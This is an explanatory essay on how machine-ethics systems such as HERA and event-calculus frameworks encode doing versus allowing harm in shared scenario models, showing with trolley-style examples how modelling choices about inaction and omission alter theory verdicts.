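# Doing and Allowing in Scenario Models Shared by Several Ethical Theories

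## Doing, allowing and ethical reasoners that share one scenario model

In the runaway trolley thought experiment from moral philosophy, a trolley is about to run over five people. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Hardly anyone disputes that he kills the one if he throws the switch. If he leaves the switch alone, it is less clear whether he kills the five, since they would have lived had he thrown it, or only lets them die, since the trolley was on its way before he was involved. Philosophers call this the difference between doing harm (bringing a harm about) and allowing harm (not preventing one that comes from elsewhere), and they disagree about whether it matters.

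The question also arises in machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to write ethical principles into programs. With some of these programs, called multi-theory reasoners, a person describes a situation once, in a formal *scenario model* that lists what the agent can do, what would follow and how good or bad that would be. Several *theory modules* then each apply one ethical principle to this description and return a verdict. Although every module works from the same facts, disagreements between the verdicts may not come from the theories alone. The *encoding*, the particular way the story is written down, determines whether doing nothing has effects of its own, so changing it can change a theory's verdict even when the theory stays the same.

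### Why a program would hold several theories

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presented HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library, and a robot that runs it and explains its verdicts to people. The library had four principles: utilitarianism, the principle of double effect, a do-no-harm principle and a Pareto principle, which rules out an option only when some alternative is better in one respect and worse in none.

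In their account, most other systems of the time either labelled specific actions as forbidden or simply maximised utility. They thought a robot should have several philosophical views available, because a plan that passes several principles may be acceptable to more people and designers can give different robots different moral characters. They also wanted the robot to hesitate and ask a human when its principles gave conflicting verdicts. The encoding therefore matters in practice, because a conflict that comes from the way somebody wrote the scenario down makes the robot interrupt people for no good reason, while an encoding that hides a real conflict lets it go ahead when it should have asked.

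### The trolley in six parts

HERA's scenario models are *causal agency models*. Each has six parts, written (A, C, F, I, u, W). In the published trolley model, the parts are as follows, where ¬ means "not" and := means "takes its value from".

| Part | What it holds | In the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| A | action variables | a1: throw the switch; a2: refrain |
| C | consequence variables | c1: the one dies; c2: the five die |
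| F | a structural equation for each consequence | c1 := a1; c2 := ¬a1 |
| I | a set of intentions for each action | I(a1) = {a1, ¬c2} |
| u | utilities, as whole numbers | u(c1) = −1, u(¬c1) = +1, u(c2) = −5, u(¬c2) = +5 |
| W | the options | a1 true and a2 false; a1 false and a2 true |

Every variable is either true or false. An option makes exactly one action true, and the structural equations then determine the rest. The definition rules out circular dependence, so a program can always compute the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on actions. An intention set must contain the action, cannot contain both a variable and its negation, and can include only consequences that the action causally influences. The bystander who throws the switch intends to throw it and intends that the five not die. His intention set leaves out the death of the one because he does not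 aim at it.

Suppose he throws the switch. Then c1 is true and c2 is false, and the utilities add up to −1 + 5 = 4. If he refrains, c1 is false and c2 is true, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle permits an option when no alternative has a higher total, so it permits throwing and forbids refraining. (Counting survival as a gain as well as death as a loss doubles the gap between the options, from 4 to 8, but leaves their order alone.)

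These sums take no notice of who caused what. Principles that do care about causes need a further device, and HERA borrows one from the causal models of the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by hand and overrides its equation, so that one can read off what would then follow. With it Lindner and colleagues define a *but-for cause*. In model M, when the agent chooses option w, y is a but-for cause of φ if two conditions hold:

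- M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ (both y and φ are true as things stand);
- M with ¬y imposed, w ⊨ ¬φ (set y to false by hand, and φ turns out false).

Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one's death. When the bystander throws it, a1 is true, and the equation c1 := a1 makes c1 true, so the first condition holds. If a1 is set to false instead, the equation makes c1 false and the one lives. Setting a1 to false also makes c2 true, meaning the five die, so throwing the switch is also a but-for cause of the five's survival.

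HERA calls any consequence that passes this test a *direct consequence* of the act, using "direct" more broadly than usual. In another of the 2017 examples, a care robot lies to an elderly man, who forms a false belief, gains motivation, exercises and ends up healthy. His health counts as a direct consequence of the lie even though it is four steps away.

The test finds no effect of refraining, because the variable a2 appears in no equation and setting it to false changes nothing. Lindner and colleagues intend this, and explain in a footnote that refraining never directly causes harm in their models, "while it might let harm happen". So in HERA, a bystander who refrains lets the five die. The notation determines this answer before any calculation, and whether an omission can count as a cause is a separate dispute.

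Two years later, Lindner and Möllney used the same six-part model to explain verdicts in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*. Their running example has one person on each track. The equations have the same form as before, each death counts −1 and each survival +1, and both options total 0. The do-no-harm principle, which forbids an action that is a but-for cause of something bad, forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining. The printed clause defining "bad" has its inequality sign reversed, and the worked example only makes sense with the sign corrected. Their deontological principle depends only on the value of the action itself. Both actions have value 0, so it permits both. Researchers have also adapted the approach to action plans, where an agent performs several acts in sequence.

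Lindner and Möllney noticed that this last verdict disagrees with many textbooks, which say that deontology forbids pulling the lever. They suggest giving pulling a negative utility, which they think is justified if the modeller believes that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing. Changing the utility from 0 to −1, for example, reverses the deontological verdict without changing the principle. They conclude that moral judgment depends both on the principles and on how people conceptualise the situation.

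### The case for a moral difference

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) introduced the trolley problem with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, five people can be saved at the expense of one. Yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

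Her explanation distinguishes negative duties, which are duties not to injure, from positive duties, which are duties to bring aid. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he weighs negative duties against each other and should do the least injury he can. The judge could bring aid only by inflicting an injury, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. Allowing, in the sense that concerns her, requires a sequence of events already under way that the agent could stop.

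Foot's driver, then, kills the five if he stays on course. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later introduced the bystander, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes as clearly choosing between killing and letting die. The equations c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1 fit both men equally well, because none of the six parts records who is at the controls or where the threat came from. Lindner and colleagues list the absence of explicit agents as a limitation, though with other principles in mind. A variable for refraining that never causes anything suits the bystander but misdescribes the driver, unless the person encoding the case notices and writes a different equation.

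Thomson's bystander case is also a problem for Foot. The bystander would kill one person to aid five, yet turning the trolley seems permissible to many people (Thomson herself later decided that it was not). This might suggest that the difference between doing and allowing doesn't matter morally. Frances Kamm's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is to put five people on each track. If the difference didn't matter, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the trolley, but most of us think he must not turn it. Lindner and Möllney's one-against-one trolley case is the same experiment with smaller numbers. It is a good test for theory modules because the same number of people die either way, so the options differ only in how the harm comes about.

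Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, appealed to rights to defend the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He argued that if other people may injure or kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, he has no real say over his own body, which in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows that we need some strong rights, but not that they must be rights against harmful action. She suggested that giving precedence to rights over the upper half of the body would satisfy Quinn's argument just as well.

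Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to close that gap. In her examples, Bob has a poisonous snakebite and must reach hospital. In one, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Bob could block it with his car but would then arrive too late. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob pushes it down the slope onto Victor. Most people accept that Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second. For Woollard, an agent does harm when a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and merely allows it when all the relevant facts about him are background conditions. The boulder's rolling, for example, is part of the sequence that kills Victor, while the absence of a wall in its path is a background condition. A rule against doing harm then protects people from others' actions intruding on what is theirs,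 and she argues that without this protection nothing would genuinely be theirs. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her later book, objects that the account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

### The case against

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) compared two men who each stand to inherit if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He watches the boy drown, ready to push him under if necessary. Rachels judged that neither man behaved morally better than the other. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that it seems worse because most actual killers have worse motives than the doctors who let patients die.

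The intuition about Smith and Jones is strong, but the inference from it is weaker. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, pointed out that the inference assumes that a factor which matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases, as if moral considerations simply added up. Quinn's answer was that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your house, but that does not make an unjustified police break-in any better.

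Another objection is that what distinguishes doing from allowing has no moral importance. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett preferred to replace "killing" and "letting die" with a clearer distinction between what happens because someone did something and what happens because he didn't. In outline, his account depends on whether most of the other ways the agent could have behaved would have led to the same outcome. If you pour salt on a slug and it dies, your relevance to the death is positive, because most other things you could have done would have left it alive. If you leave it in the path of a car, your relevance is negative, because most of the things you could have done would also have ended in its death. Drawn this way, the distinction seems morally irrelevant, since it is hard to see why the number of alternative movements should affect guilt.

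Quinn replied with a case in which the count goes wrong. If Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle and close a circuit, and an explosion will kill Bill. Any movement at all would prevent it. On Bennett's count Henry's stillness is positively relevant to the death, although intuitively Henry only lets Bill die. (Bennett had an example for the other side: a man who finds himself sitting on someone's chest, and who suffocates her just by staying where he is.)

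Kagan's most uncomfortable point for a programmer is that counterfactual tests, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, can misclassify allowing as doing. One such test is whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had never existed. Suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Without the king, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so the king counts as a killer under this test, though he plainly just let his brother die. If the test is instead whether the harm would have occurred had the agent reacted differently, every allowing becomes a doing. For example, a woman who drowned while someone watched would have lived if the onlooker had not refused to save her. HERA's but-for test is of this second, narrower kind, and it preserves the distinction between doing and allowing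 only because refraining has its own variable, which appears in no equation.

### Moving, aiming and allowing

Two neighbouring distinctions are easy to confuse with this one, and a scenario model can easily contain one of them in place of it.

Whether an agent moves does not determine whether he does harm or merely allows it. Foot remarked that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled, so a person can do harm by staying at home. A person can also allow harm by moving. In a case Woollard takes from Jeff McMahan, Other will become disfigured without an expensive operation and seizes Agent's wallet to pay for it. Agent chases Other and takes the wallet back, but he merely allows the disfigurement that follows.

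In a trolley-style encoding of that case, a1 is taking the wallet back and c is the disfigurement, with c := a1 and u(c) = −1. If Agent takes the wallet, a1 and c are both true, and setting a1 to false makes c false. Taking back one's own wallet therefore counts as a but-for cause of harm, just as throwing the switch did, and the do-no-harm principle forbids it. This encoding distinguishes action from inaction.

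In a pair of cases from Woollard, a car stands between Victor and the rolling boulder, and Bob drives it away to get to hospital. She holds that Bob allows the death if the car is his, because he withdraws his own help, but does harm if it is Victor's, because he removes Victor's own protection. Both cases give the same equation, in which Victor dies exactly when Bob drives off, and none of the six parts can record who owns the car. Her classification is open to dispute, but a modeller who accepts it has to add the difference manually.

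Whether an agent does or allows harm is also separate from whether he aims at it. Someone who wants another person dead may deliberately let him die, as Foot observed, and her driver kills a man whose death he does not want. She also used a case to argue that aim explains less than it seems to. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect that helps no one, yet Foot thinks this case is clearly different from withholding a scarce drug from one patient to save five, because the hospital would inflict an injury in order to bring aid.

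| Case | Does the agent move? | Doing or allowing? | Does the agent aim at the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander throws the switch | yes | doing | no |
| Bystander leaves it alone | no | allowing | no |
| Smith drowns his cousin | yes | doing | yes |
| Jones watches his cousin drown | no | allowing | yes |
| Agent takes back his wallet | yes | allowing | no |
| Actor stays at home | no | doing | either |
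| Hospital makes the gas | yes | doing | no |

The hospital and the bystander at the switch have identical entries, yet many people would allow the bystander to act but not the hospital. So the theories could still disagree even if the scenario model recorded all three features correctly.

### What each theory holds about the distinction

Standard consequentialism judges an option by how good its outcome is and gives no separate weight to whether harm is done or allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing, consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. The difference can still matter indirectly to a consequentialist, for instance if a practice of killing has worse effects than a practice of letting die, but then the model should include those effects. A consequentialist module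 should therefore never judge two options differently when their outcomes are equally good. HERA's utilitarian principle meets this standard in the trolley case. The do-no-harm principle does not, although Lindner and Möllney class it as consequentialist. With one person on each track, it forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining, even though the outcomes are equally good.

The Kantian test of an action is whether everybody could act on its maxim, the principle the person is acting on. Kantian duties are either perfect or imperfect. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make a lying promise, allows no exceptions for convenience. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, requires a person to take their welfare as one of his own ends but leaves him latitude about when and how much to help. Killing mostly violates a perfect duty, while failing to rescue mostly falls under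 an imperfect one, so the division is close to the one between doing and allowing. The two divisions don't always match, because a borrower who never repays breaks a perfect duty by doing nothing. To represent the duty to help correctly, a Kantian module has to permit some failures to help but forbid resolving never to help anybody.

Double effect, which HERA renders as five conditions, is about intention. It sometimes permits a harm as a foreseen side effect where it would forbid the same harm as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns against reading it as a distinction between causing harm and allowing it. An omission can fail the test as easily as an act can. The entry reports an argument by Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock about terminal sedation, in which doctors sedate a dying patient whose pain they cannot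 otherwise treat and withhold food and water. The three argue that double effect, applied consistently, would forbid doctors to withdraw life-prolonging treatment with the intention of hastening death, even though law and medical ethics usually accept the practice. This may be a reason to doubt the doctrine, but a module that implements it must still be able to assess omissions and forbid some of them.

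## How inaction enters the list of options

A theory module can evaluate doing nothing only if the scenario model represents it. Formalisms differ in how they do this, and a trolley case with two side tracks shows the differences better than the usual case with one. Suppose five people are on the main track, one is on a siding to the left and two are on a siding to the right. The bystander can switch the trolley left, switch it right or leave the switch alone.

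### Refraining as one more action

Lindner and colleagues give refraining its own action variable in HERA. They point out in a footnote that ¬a1, "the bystander does not throw the switch", isn't enough when there are more than two options. Let a1 be switching left, a2 switching right and a3 leaving the switch alone. The person on the left dies if a1 is true, the two on the right die if a2 is true, and the five die if neither a1 nor a2 is true (¬a1 ∧ ¬a2). Each death again counts −1 and each survival +1.

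| Option | Who dies | Total utility | Is ¬a1 true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: switch left | one | −1 + 2 + 5 = 6 | no |
| a2: switch right | two | 1 − 2 + 5 = 4 | yes |
| a3: leave alone | five | 1 + 2 − 5 = −2 | yes |

¬a1 ("not switching left") is true both when the bystander switches right, killing two people, and when he leaves the switch alone, letting five die. The do-no-harm principle forbids switching right but permits leaving the switch alone, so it does not apply uniformly to ¬a1.

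The conjunction ¬a1 ∧ ¬a2 singles out inaction, but it can't be an option in HERA, because each option has to make one action true. It can't be a cause under the but-for test either, because a cause there must be a single variable or its negation.

A named variable also gives refraining a utility and a set of intentions. Since a3 appears in no equation, it influences no consequence that the agent could intend, so the set can contain only a3. Rachels's Jones, watching his cousin drown, would intend only to stand there. A modeller could instead make the deaths of the five depend on a3. This would not change who dies under each option, but it would make refraining a cause of harm, which Lindner and colleagues wanted to rule out.

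Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, also name the inactive option but take the opposite view of it. In their example, all the other students on a course have borrowed the same book, and a library program must decide whether to use their data to recommend it to a student who is revising the night before a test. The alternative, "ignore the book", has its own outcomes: the student passes with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.7. They say in a footnote that they count ignoring the book as an action, perhaps an act of discrimination, and assess it in the same way as recommending. Modellers who name the inactive option therefore still have to choose between the two views of inaction.

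### Doing nothing for a while

In a plan, an agent can also wait before acting. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) includes in every planning task an empty action, ε, which has no preconditions and no effects. HERA's variable for refraining is an ordinary action variable that the modeller has labelled "refrain", whereas ε does nothing by definition.

The empty action also fills the time points at which the agent does nothing. The trolley moves at time points 1 and 2 whatever the bystander does, so the formalism adds empty actions to each plan until it covers those moments. The plan ⟨pull⟩ becomes ⟨pull, ε, ε⟩, and the empty plan becomes ⟨ε, ε, ε⟩. A modeller can also write ⟨ε, pull, ε⟩ for a bystander who hesitates and then pulls the lever. By the time he pulls it, the trolley is already on the track with the five people, and they die. A HERA model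 could distinguish this from never pulling only if the modeller added "pull late" as a separate action.

But the empty action, ε, doesn't record what the agent failed to do. In the three-option case, it stands for both not switching left and not switching right. It also has the same moral value throughout a task, so waiting when pulling the lever could still save someone is intrinsically no worse than waiting when it is too late.

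The paper uses the word "plan" inconsistently. By its definition, a plan must reach the goal, which in the trolley example is that the five survive. Doing nothing leaves them dead, so the empty sequence isn't a plan for this task, yet Lindner and colleagues give moral verdicts on "the empty plan". I think most readers would agree that they are right to do so, since inaction is the main alternative to pulling the lever.

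 A program that applied the definition strictly and judged only sequences that reach the goal would give no verdict on inaction at all.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with stated probabilities. A solution specifies an action for every situation at every time step, so waiting has to be an action too. In the paper's example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits an hour, he dies with probability 0.6 and otherwise faces the same choice again. His regular delivery comes after two hours.

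With each death valued at −10, they calculate an expected utility of −5 for stealing immediately. Their numbers also give values for the two ways of waiting:

- wait an hour, then steal: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8;
- wait both hours: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0.6 × (−10) = −8.4.

The model can therefore distinguish delaying a theft from never stealing. But it also counts Hal as waiting when he has no choice. If he dies early, he "waits" until the two hours are up, and in a larger version of the example he may be under arrest and able only to wait. This causes no problem in the experiments, where the theories are applied to deaths and thefts. Under a theory in which waiting can be blameworthy, the model would also need a check for whether Hal could have done anything else.

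### One omission for every act not performed

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, build this check into the definition of an omission. They use the event calculus, a formal language for working out which facts hold at which times as events occur. Each omission is tied to a particular act and occurs when that act is possible, no higher-priority event overtakes it, and the agent doesn't perform it. Therefore, when Hal is under arrest, he doesn't omit to steal.

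In the three-option case, a bystander who leaves the switch alone commits two omissions, one for each direction. If he switches right, he still omits to switch left. Recording this omission is useful because a module can then count it against him that he killed two people when he could have killed only one. HERA can compare the two options, but it has no separate item for this omission.

The number of omissions depends on how many acts the modeller lists. If the bystander could also shout a warning, standing still involves a third omission, although his behaviour is the same. Berreby and colleagues accept that a single failure to act may contain "very many omissions". In a module that added up omissions, his inaction would get a worse rating as the list grew.

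Timing also affects the number of omissions. To stop an omission from recurring at every time point, the program treats an act as impossible for one time point after the agent omits it. If a switch is available from time 1 to time 5 and the bystander never throws it, he omits to throw it at times 1, 3 and 5. He also can't change his mind and throw it at time 2, because the program treats that as impossible.

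Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses negation instead. In this logic of Kant's universal law test, Does(a, b) means that agent a performs action b, and ¬Does(a, b) means that a omits b. Like ¬a1, a single negation can't distinguish leaving the switch alone from switching it the other way. The logic can also make general statements, however, using ∀ for "every":

- ¬Does(kim, help(lee)): Kim does not help Lee;
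- ∀x ¬Does(kim, help(x)): Kim helps nobody;
- ∀b ¬Does(kim, b): Kim does nothing at all.

A Kantian module must distinguish the first two to represent the duty to help. Olson's maxims can also include the purpose of an omission. The formula For(¬Does(jones, rescue(boy)), Inherits(jones)) means that Jones leaves the boy unrescued in order to inherit, which HERA's intention set for refraining can't express.

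The published grammar cannot express the causal claim implied by the maxim of doing nothing at all. Any maxim implies that the behaviour causes its purpose, but the grammar allows only one Does statement, negated or not, as a cause. Extending the grammar would probably fix this.

A more basic limitation is that ¬Does doesn't require the agent to have been able to act. In this sense, somebody asleep in another city omits to throw the switch. A maxim requires the agent to will its purpose, which excludes the sleeper, but it includes no check on what else she could have done. The logic also doesn't keep a list of options. It evaluates one maxim at a time, so inaction gets a verdict only if somebody writes a maxim for it.

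### Refraining as a choice

Stit logic gets the ability condition from its definition of refraining. "Stit" stands for "sees to it that", and the logic describes what an agent's choices guarantee without naming individual acts. In the version developed by the philosophers John Horty and Nuel Belnap, an agent sees to it that A if her choice guarantees A and A was not guaranteed whatever she chose. She refrains from seeing to it that A if she sees to it that she does not see to it that A:

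[stit: ¬[stit: A]]

Refraining amounts to not doing something one could have done. Suppose the bystander can switch the trolley left or right, or leave the switch alone. If he switches it right or leaves the switch alone, he refrains from sending it left, because his choice guarantees that he doesn't send it left and he could have. If the switch is jammed and can't send the trolley left, he doesn't refrain, because he couldn't have sent it left whatever he chose.

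No choice counts as inactive in this logic, though. Leaving the switch alone guarantees that the trolley stays on the main track, and another choice would have sent it elsewhere. The bystander therefore sees to it that the trolley stays there, just as he could have seen to it that the trolley went left. A modeller who thinks inaction is morally special has to mark it separately.

The table counts the items that represent inaction or omission at a single decision point. The count for Olson's logic is based on a vocabulary whose only acts are the two switching acts. For stit, the table counts one refraining for each track the bystander could have chosen but didn't.

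| Representation | He leaves the switch alone | He switches left |
|---|---|---|
| Named refrain variable | 1 | 0 |
| Negations of the two switching acts | 2 | 1 |
| Empty action | 1 | 0 |
| Event-calculus omissions | 2 | 1 |
| Olson's ¬Does statements | 2 | 1 |
| Stit refrainings | 2 | 2 |

### When the list leaves inaction out

Some published models omit the option of doing nothing, even when the accompanying story includes it. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, adapted HERA's models to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. They describe a trolley case in which the agent can pull a lever or refrain. But "pull" is the only action in their model, and every option must make exactly one action true, as in HERA, so pulling is the only option.

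The model can still calculate what would happen without the pull. Its equations make the first five people survive if the agent pulls and the sixth survive if he doesn't, so an intervention that sets "pull" to false results in the five dying and the sixth surviving. But the model doesn't include refraining as an option for a theory module to judge.

Leaving refraining off the list doesn't affect the basic Kantian verdict on pulling, which depends on how pulling treats each person and not on how it compares with alternatives. But it would cause a serious problem for a utilitarian module. Suppose the tracks are reversed, so that pulling kills five people and saves one, and we add HERA's utilities. Pulling then totals −5 + 1 = −4, and refraining would total 5 − 1 = 4. If "pull" is the only option listed, no alternative has a higher total, so HERA's utilitarian principle permits killing five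 people to save one. If the modeller adds refraining, the same principle forbids pulling.

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) gives a larger example, in which a doctor chooses among three experimental treatments for 100 patients but has no option of treating nobody. The paper tests the choice with two accounts of what is good. One counts cures as good and deaths as bad. The other is based on the right to life, and also counts it as good when a patient's condition stays the same, because nobody has violated that patient's right. The last row below adds the missing option, assuming that all 100 untreated patients stay as they are.

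| Option | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total: cures and deaths | Total: right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No treatment (added) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

On the first account, act utilitarianism chooses Gamma whether or not the list includes the option of giving no treatment. On the second, it chooses Alpha from the published list but switches to no treatment when that option is added. The principle of least bad consequence, which compares the worst result of each option, also permits Alpha from the published list, because Alpha's worst result, 20 deaths, is the lowest. It forbids Alpha when the option of no treatment is added.

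Berreby and colleagues distinguish theories that compare options from theories that assess each one separately. When options are assessed separately, adding one can't change the verdict on treatments Alpha, Beta or Gamma, but it can give the doctor something he may do. Their rule against killing forbids all three treatments but would permit treating nobody, so the apparent dilemma arises because the list omits that option.

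Inaction can also disappear during a calculation. The 2018 event-calculus program checks what would have happened otherwise by reversing the agent's choices, on the assumption that only one choice is possible at a time. The three-option trolley violates this assumption. If the bystander switches left, he also omits to switch right at the same moment, and the program reverses both. The only alternative it produces is switching right, so it never checks what would have happened if he had left the switch alone.

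## Whether an omission counts as a cause

A scenario model can include inaction without treating it as a cause. In HERA, inaction causes nothing, because Lindner and Möllney's rule keeps the refrain variable out of every structural equation. This rule determines which causal facts every theory module receives.

### Two names for standing still

Take the original trolley model, with c1 := a1 for the death of the one and c2 := ¬a1 for the deaths of the five. Suppose the bystander refrains, so that a1 is false and a2 is true. Both ¬a1, "he does not throw the switch", and a2, "he refrains", now describe what he is doing. The but-for test treats them differently:

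- Set a1 to true, and the equation makes c2 false. The five live, so ¬a1 is a but-for cause of their deaths.
- Set a2 to false, and a1 stays false, so c2 stays true. The five die anyway, so a2 is not a but-for cause of their deaths.

The model therefore contains the information that the five die because nobody threw the switch, but HERA's principles do not use it. Lindner and colleagues define direct consequences only for variables without a negation sign, and Lindner and Möllney's do-no-harm formula covers only what the performed action, here a2, causes.

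HERA's explanations have the same gap. In the case with one person on each track, one reason it gives for its verdict on refraining is that the death of the person on the main track "is not caused". This is true if refraining is modeled as a2 but false if it is modeled as ¬a1, and a listener can't know that the model has two names for the same conduct.

### Swapping the equation

Suppose we replace c2 := ¬a1 with c2 := a2, so that the five die if the bystander refrains. This is the same claim in English, and it gives the same outcomes. If he throws the switch, a2 is false and the five live, and if he refrains, a2 is true and they die.

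The causal facts differ, though. When he refrains, setting a2 to false now makes c2 false, so refraining causes the deaths. When he throws the switch, setting a1 to false leaves a2 false and the five still live, so throwing the switch no longer causes their rescue.

This happens because the test changes one act variable and leaves the other alone. Neither act is true after the test removes a1 from the case where the bystander throws the switch, or a2 from the case where he refrains. Every option makes exactly one act true, so this state isn't an option, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a bystander neither to throw a switch nor to refrain from throwing it. The two equations give the same result for every option he has, and differ only for this state and the equally impossible one in which both acts are true.

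Since no option covers these two states, a modeller can fill them in freely, which gives four equations that all fit the story.

| Equation for the five deaths | Neither act true | Both acts true | Does throwing cause the rescue? | Does a2 cause the deaths? | Does ¬a1 cause the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 := ¬a1 | they die | they live | yes | no | yes |
| c2 := a2 | they live | they die | no | yes | no |
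| c2 := ¬a1 ∧ a2 | they live | they live | no | yes | yes |
| c2 := ¬a1 ∨ a2 | they die | they die | yes | no | no |

HERA's rule permits only the top row, because ¬a1 is the only formula that fits the story without mentioning a2. No row includes both the claim that throwing the switch saves the five and the claim that refraining kills them, although many people would accept both. The test takes both answers from the state in which neither act is true, so they can never both be yes.

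The swap also conflicts with the published intention set, {a1, ¬c2}. Under HERA's rules, an agent can intend only what his action influences, and with c2 := a2, throwing the switch does not influence what happens to the five.

Banning impossible states from the test wouldn't help, because the test also needs the state in which neither act is true to show that throwing the switch kills the one. A modeller could instead have the test swap refraining for throwing, and throwing for refraining. All four equations would then give the same answers, but refraining would cause the five deaths under every one of them, and HERA would lose the distinction that its silent variable was meant to preserve.

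Lindner and Möllney justify their choice by writing that a harm counts as caused when the agent could have avoided it "by doing less", and someone who refrains cannot do any less. On this view, the state in which neither act is true is something like the scene without the bystander, in which the trolley still kills the five. But this comes close to asking whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had never existed, the test that misclassified Kagan's king. A modeller who read the state this way would have to write the brother's death as an effect of the king's refusal.

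### Omissions as events

The event-calculus models of Berreby and colleagues did not at first represent omissions. Their 2017 framework had actions and automatic events, which occur by themselves as soon as their preconditions hold. Every theory module that needed causal information read it from one shared record, which had no entry for a bystander who did nothing.

The 2018 version adds omissions as another kind of event. A program must represent them somehow to assign responsibility for not rescuing a drowning child, though Berreby and colleagues say they don't mean to settle the philosophical debate about omissions. They tie each omission to an act because philosophers have found free-standing "negative events" hard to make sense of.

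An omission in this model changes nothing in the world. When tracing causes, however, the program gives an omission the opposite of the omitted act's effects. Turning off a light would stop it being on, so omitting to turn it off "initiates" its still being on. Similarly, throwing the switch would take the trolley off the main track, so omitting to throw it initiates the trolley's being there. The trolley's being there is a precondition of the collision with the five, so the omission causes their deaths. Because the program derives the omission's effects from the act's, the modeller has no equation to choose.

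The model has four causal relations. An event *causes* an automatic event if it makes one of its preconditions true and both events occur. It *enables* a later act or omission in the same way, but "enables" is a weaker word than "causes" because the other agent still has a choice. An event *prevents* an automatic event if it removes a precondition while all the others hold, and the automatic event then doesn't occur. It *excludes* an act if it removes a precondition in this way and the act never becomes possible. Excluding an act also excludes its omission, because an agent can omit only an act they could have done.

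Suppose Ben stands further along the main track and Dora stands beside the side track. Each has a brake that can stop the trolley if it comes their way, but neither uses it.

| Relation | The bystander leaves the switch alone | The bystander throws the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | the five deaths | the death of the one |
| Prevents | the death of the one | the five deaths |
| Enables | Ben's choice about his brake | Dora's choice about her brake |
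| Excludes | Dora's choice | Ben's choice |

The columns mirror each other exactly, whereas in HERA the refrain variable would leave the left-hand column empty. A theory module can still tell acts from omissions, because the causal record shows which one began a chain. But it has to check the record, since the word "causes" is used for both.

Berreby and colleagues then test each causal link against other ways in which things might have gone. Three of their four checks are counterfactual, and the last keeps the omission in place and looks at what could have followed. Here they are for the link between the bystander's omission and the five deaths:

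- *Simple counterfactual validity*: would the deaths have failed to occur if he had thrown the switch and everything else had stayed the same? Yes.
- *Cruciality*: was his omission the only way to the deaths, so that nothing anyone else chose could have led to them without it? Yes, because once the trolley is on the side track it can't reach the five.
- *Extrinsic necessity*: would the five have died whatever anyone did, even if he had thrown the switch? No.
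- *Elicited necessity*: did his omission make the deaths unavoidable? No, because Ben could still brake.

The answers for Ben's omission are the same except on elicited necessity, because after him nobody could stop the trolley. Berreby and colleagues suggest that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce an agent's responsibility and the other three properties tend to increase it. If so, Ben is somewhat more responsible than the bystander, only because he had the last chance. That seems plausible for two strangers, but less so if throwing the switch was the first man's job.

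By default, enabling doesn't extend to later effects in a causal chain. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, then under this default John has enabled Pat's action but hasn't caused the harm. Legal theorists disagree about such cases, and Berreby and colleagues show that one extra rule would make John a cause. Adding that rule would change the facts for every module that reads the shared causal record.

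### From omissions back to absences

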